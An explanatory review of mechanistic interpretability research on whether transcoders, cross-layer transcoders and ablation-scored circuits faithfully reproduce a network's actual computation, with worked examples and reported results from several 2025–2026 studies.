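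With the rule, one can also bound the error for all inputs without running any of them. The curve under the rectangles has a known maximum slope, so the positions and widths of the rectangles limit how far the sum can be from the integral. The number of steps in this calculation is proportional to the number of neurons. The resulting bounds at the network's four frequencies were 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. A bound of 100% would be no better than assuming that the layer contributes nothing. When Yip and colleagues ran all the inputs, the actual error was 3% to 5%.

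The bounds are more than ten times the actual error because they do not account for how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. The researchers could not yet describe this cancellation efficiently. The bounds also cover only the absolute-value part of the layer, so they do not prove that the network's answers are correct.

The networks also vary in how well they fit the account. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random starts, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. Of these 100, 78 followed the doubled-phase rule closely at all their main frequencies, and 54 had roughly evenly spread phases. Even so, the actual integration errors in the 100 networks were below 0.1 for 295 of the 358 frequencies. Assuming that the layer contributes nothing would give an error of 0.85.

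## Replacement models and circuits that match outputs by different steps

In the modular-addition networks, researchers could work out what a feed-forward layer does from its weights. Large language models have far more neurons, and many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often study a simplified version of the model, made by training a more readable replacement for its feed-forward layers or by cutting the model down to a circuit. Either kind of simplified version can produce the same outputs as the original model by different steps.

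### From describing activations to modelling a computation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not show how a feed-forward layer turns one set of features into another. An output feature usually depends on many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so an input feature's effect on it changes from prompt to prompt.

A transcoder avoids this problem by standing in for the layer. It reads the layer's input *x* and predicts the layer's output as

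$$\hat y = \sum_i a_i\, d_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^\top x - b_i).$$

The vector $e_i$ and threshold $b_i$ determine when feature *i* is active, and $d_i$ is what the feature writes. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features, so only a few are active at once. If feature *s* writes to the residual stream and feature *t* in a later layer's transcoder reads from it, the direct contribution of *s* to *t* is

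$$a_s\,(d_s^\top e_t).$$

The first factor depends on the input, while the second is a fixed weight. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this split to trace circuits. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, its transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity and human interpretability.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated how much changed with the move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations contain, and it is valid as a description if its features are understandable and fit the activations. A transcoder computes an approximation of the layer's outputs from its inputs. It can have understandable features and a low error on its training data yet use a different mechanism from the layer's, so the two may behave differently on other inputs. Olah calls agreement between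 the mechanisms mechanistic faithfulness.

Each transcoder replaces only one layer and has to predict what that layer adds to the residual stream, which limits how much its steps can differ from the model's, though they can still differ within the layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same contents in memory after every step, which would probably force them to use the same algorithm.

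### A memorised point in an absolute-value layer

Olah's example is a layer that returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The training inputs have random values between −1 and 1 in some coordinates and 0 in the rest. A transcoder trained on them learned almost exactly the layer's own neurons, two for each coordinate. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, recur throughout the data. When it made up 5% of the examples, the transcoder also learned a feature that adds

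$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b)$$

to the output. Take λ = 1 and *b* = 2. On the input *p*, the dot product is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it writes *p*, which is the correct output. On (1, 0, 0, …) the dot product is only 1 and the feature stays inactive. Meanwhile, the ordinary features for the first three coordinates had shifted so that they were no longer active on *p*. The transcoder could therefore handle *p* with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The layer itself has no special treatment for *p*.

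A transcoder forms a feature for a memorised point only if the data repeat that point and training penalises active features. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the repetition and the penalty. A real language model may well have memorised some of its training data, and a feature for a point it had memorised would correctly describe the model. Finding such a feature therefore doesn't show whether the model or only the transcoder memorised the point.

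The two mechanisms differ in their Jacobians. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. For the first three coordinates at *p*, the layer and the memorising feature have

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 0&1&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\ 1&1&1\\ 1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the first coordinate rises to 1.1, the layer's output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), but the feature's becomes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

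Olah therefore adds a penalty during training, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. In this example it is 6, although the outputs at *p* agree perfectly. Computing whole Jacobians would be too expensive for a real model, but one can estimate the penalty from random directions. If *A* is the difference between the Jacobians and *v* is a random unit vector in *K* dimensions, then

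$$\lVert A\rVert_F^2 = K\, E_v \lVert A v\rVert^2,$$

and backpropagation can compute *Av* cheaply.

Comparing Jacobians is a reasonable way to compare mechanisms in a single ReLU layer, because the layer's Jacobian is the sum, over its active neurons, of each neuron's output weights times its input weights. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the list of weights but not the Jacobian. With the penalty, the memorising feature disappeared from Olah's transcoder, but the features for the first three coordinates were still slightly rotated.

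A transcoder could match the Jacobian without matching the mechanism. It can add features with large weights and high thresholds, which are barely active and so incur little sparsity penalty, but have large derivatives. Olah reduces this risk with a penalty that comes closer to counting active features.

In real models, a perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's may not be desirable. Olah expects these models to spread each feature over several neurons that also serve other features. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, the layer's Jacobian should have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other things the neurons help represent. A good transcoder would leave out the small ones, so it is unclear how poor a match has to be before it indicates a wrong mechanism. Olah describes the whole note as preliminary.

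### How closely trained transcoders match

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) measured how closely the Jacobians of existing transcoders match those of the layers they replace. For one transcoder in Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was only about 0.3. Features that copy single neurons, which the paper defines as features whose input and output weights both closely match the same neuron's, reached the same 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

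The other features were also less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders, each with a million features, that differed only in their random starting weights. About 22,000 features appeared in both, which is close to the number of neurons in the layer (20,480, counting positive and negative activations separately). About half of these shared features were copies of neurons.

Some of the remaining features may still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases. The transcoder's best feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while single neurons almost never were. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases as separate features. An alignment of 0.3 also does not prove that the mechanism is wrong, because features can be spread over neurons, as Olah points out.

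A network with sparse neurons removes that ambiguity. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories in which each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons and only the eight most active may contribute at each token. The layer therefore already has the form that a transcoder assumes. They trained a transcoder and an SAE with the same number of features and the same limit of eight:

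| Method | Normalised squared error | Average cosine between each neuron's output vector and the closest feature's |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

The transcoder did better on both measures, but a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The transcoder could have reproduced the layer exactly, but it learned a close approximation with noticeably different parts. The average counts every neuron equally, so rarely active neurons may account for some of the gap while adding little to the error.

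### Two steps that become one

A transcoder for a single layer cannot skip a layer, but some replacement models allow this by design. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to trace computations in Anthropic's models. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ holds the activations of the features at layer *k*, the predicted output of layer ℓ is

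$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}.$$

Cross-layer transcoders make circuits shorter, because successive layers often just strengthen the same feature. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the longer graph also showed the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, which then reinforced them. The shorter graph omits this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the exchange happens in the model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

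When Ameisen and colleagues study a prompt, they add each layer's prediction error back into the replacement model, so its output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's, whatever its features do. Matching outputs therefore can't show whether the two models use the same steps. To test this, they changed features and compared how the two models responded. The responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

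The replacement also holds attention weights fixed, so its graphs can miss the main step of a computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to features of option B but did not show how the model determined that this option was correct.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tests whether steps disappear in a network where the right answer is known. Its four inputs, *a* to *d*, are each 1 or −1, and it computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). The researchers set the weights by hand so that the first layer finds which pairs differ and the second checks that both do. These are the neurons' values on two inputs:

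| Layer | Neuron | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | *g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | *i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1) | 1 | 0 |

A single step can also compute *i* correctly. For example, ReLU(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d* − 3) is 1 on the first input in the table and 0 on the other 15 possible inputs. Four units like this, one for each input with a true answer, give the correct *i* without using *e*, *f*, *g* or *h*.

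The trained cross-layer transcoder found a solution like this. It reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, but under enough sparsity pressure, none of its second-layer features was active. Four first-layer features detected the inputs whose answer was true and wrote the values for both layers directly. Four others detected that a pair did not differ and corrected the values. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept the two steps, and the second step read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*.

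### Why the penalty favours early features

The sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* helps to explain the shortcut. For each feature, it is proportional to

$$\tanh\big(c\, \lVert W_i \rVert\, a_i\big),$$

where *c* is a constant and $W_i$ joins everything the feature writes, in all layers, into one long vector. If a feature writes vectors of equal length to *N* layers, the joined vector is only $\sqrt N$ times as long as one of them. Using *N* separate features would cost *N* times as much as using one.

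On the input (1, −1, −1, 1), the original method needs active features for *e*, *h* and *i*. If each writes a vector of length 1 and *c* = 1, the penalty is 3 tanh(1) ≈ 2.28. A single feature that writes all three values has length √3 and a penalty of tanh(√3) ≈ 0.94. This reduction does not extend to every input. When the answer was false, the trained transcoder used two or three features, while the original network has at most one active neuron.

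Evidence from language models is less direct. The researchers trained cross-layer and separate transcoders on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also used existing transcoders of both kinds to build circuits for Gemma 2 2B. In the cross-layer circuits, nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while in the other circuits the contribution built up roughly evenly with depth.

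Cross-layer and separate transcoders can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma completes the list "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". The cross-layer circuit looks like pure memorisation, with early features for particular words leading almost directly to the answer. The circuit from separate transcoders combines features for the word "sell" with features for present-tense verbs. Changing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. They found no counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer circuit.

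The steering result is good evidence that the verb features can affect the model's answer in both texts, but it does not show that the rest of the longer circuit is right. The researchers accept that Gemma may really use a shallow lookup here and that the separate transcoders may have added steps. They suggest penalising what a feature writes to each layer separately. One person who tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

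### Whether the steps matter if the answers agree

When the researchers posted their results online, one reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. The four-unit shortcut would fail this test on the input (2, −1, 1, 1), where the original network has *e* = 2 and *i* = 1, but the shortcut's four units are all inactive and give *i* = 0.

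The researchers agreed that such a test would be useful, but they did not agree that it defines faithfulness. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Their outputs would match on every new pair, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong for the other. Another reader asked whether the second step matters, since a single layer can compute the whole function. The researchers answered that a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and that this model used two steps.

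The disagreement is smaller if changes made inside the network count as new inputs. Blocking the first layer's output from reaching the second makes *i* zero in the original, but the one-step circuit predicts no change. The missing step therefore matters for predicting the effect of editing or removing part of the model, even if the two versions agree on every ordinary input.

### Scoring a circuit in an altered network

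A circuit made from the model's own components avoids the problem of a trained replacement, but testing it requires changing the model. Researchers keep the connections in the circuit and replace the signals on all the others with zeros, average values, or values from another prompt (resampling). They then score how closely the outputs match the intact model's.

Replacing signals outside a circuit can change how the components inside it work. Suppose a component computes ReLU(*u* + *s* − 1), where *u* is 0 or 1 and *s* is always 1, so the component normally outputs *u*. If a circuit includes *u* but not *s*, replacing *s* with its average changes nothing, but replacing it with zero makes the output always 0. A cruder circuit that doesn't need *s* could then score higher.

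Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this change in a circuit's surroundings "context distortion." They tested whether it makes the worse of two equal-sized circuits score better on a standard measure, the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the intact model's. They used separate prompts to judge which circuit was better, based on how often its answer matched the intact model's or, for one task about years, how often it was correct.

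They ran four automated search methods on tasks in pretrained models, including indirect object identification and completing acronyms. Even with resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The average loss in these cases was only one or two percentage points. Some disagreement is expected, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall and still give a different top answer more often.

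Zeroing produced much larger errors. When Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping connections in and out of a published circuit for comparing years, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. In one artificial network with a known mechanism, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, with an average loss of 61 points. Since the known circuit agreed with the network 99.9% of the time, the score must often have ranked badly damaged circuits above the correct one.

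To test the explanation, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on two sets of prompts, and restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough. This supports context distortion as a cause, but the search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair, and some restorations might also reverse a correct ranking.

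Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may supply information the circuit could not compute itself, so they do not propose restoration as a new score. Their measure of the better circuit is also limited, because it too relies on resampling and because a circuit can match the model's answers without being the real mechanism.

### Many perfect circuits in a small network

Many circuits in the same network can match its outputs perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 85 of its circuits computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

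Each circuit then had many possible interpretations. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if values above 0.25 count as "true", and AND if only values above 0.75 do. Méloux and colleagues looked for combinations of such labels that were consistent throughout a circuit, and found an average of 536 for each of the 85 circuits.

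Starting from a candidate algorithm and then looking for it among the neurons can also produce incompatible explanations. One study took two ways of building XOR from simpler logical operations and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. It found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Incompatible explanations can therefore all pass the interchange test even without flexible alignment maps.

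Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

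These counts partly reflect a lenient test. Many of the circuits may differ by only a few connections, and a circuit passes if it can produce the answer alone, even if the intact network doesn't rely on it. Removing a circuit from the intact network could rule out some candidates, but it would not always leave just one, because some networks contain redundant mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation.

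They leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network's behaviour can use any explanation that lets them do this well. But if two explanations place the same intermediate result in different neurons, they can predict different effects of removing one of those neurons, so that person may still have to choose between them.

### What networks with known mechanisms can validate

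The cross-layer transcoder's error was visible because the Boolean network's designers knew every step of its computation. A failure on such a small network is more informative about a method than a success. A method that shows a nonexistent shortcut in a five-neuron network could do the same in a language model, whereas a success may only mean that the small network lacks whatever makes real models difficult to interpret.

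The results of Geng and colleagues suggest that this matters. They used ten networks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with specified circuits, as well as four tasks in pretrained models. Among circuits found by automated search, the score preferred the worse one more often in the pretrained models, whichever replacement they used:

| Replacement for outside signals | InterpBench | Pretrained models |
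|---|---|---|
| Values from another prompt | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Averages | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The two groups differ in their tasks, models and candidate circuits, so comparing them doesn't show why the rates are lower in InterpBench. Still, the gap makes the InterpBench rates a poor guide to the rates in the pretrained models.

A known circuit can still be hard to use as a standard. For one InterpBench network, the 30 listed connections left out part of the computation, and Geng and colleagues had to include 587 to reproduce the known circuit's outputs. Published circuits for pretrained models are even less certain. The one for completing Python documentation matched its model on only 34% of held-out answers, and one of the automated methods averaged 37%.

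The sparse language model from Korznikov and colleagues offers a compromise, since it processes ordinary text and its basic units are known. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", they found 11 neurons that kept "eat" at 95% of its original probability when all other neurons were set to zero. Removing those 11 still left 20% of the probability. Researchers can therefore use the model to test whether a transcoder recovers the right neurons, but they still have to find the right circuit for each prompt with the kind of search and ablation whose reliability is in question.
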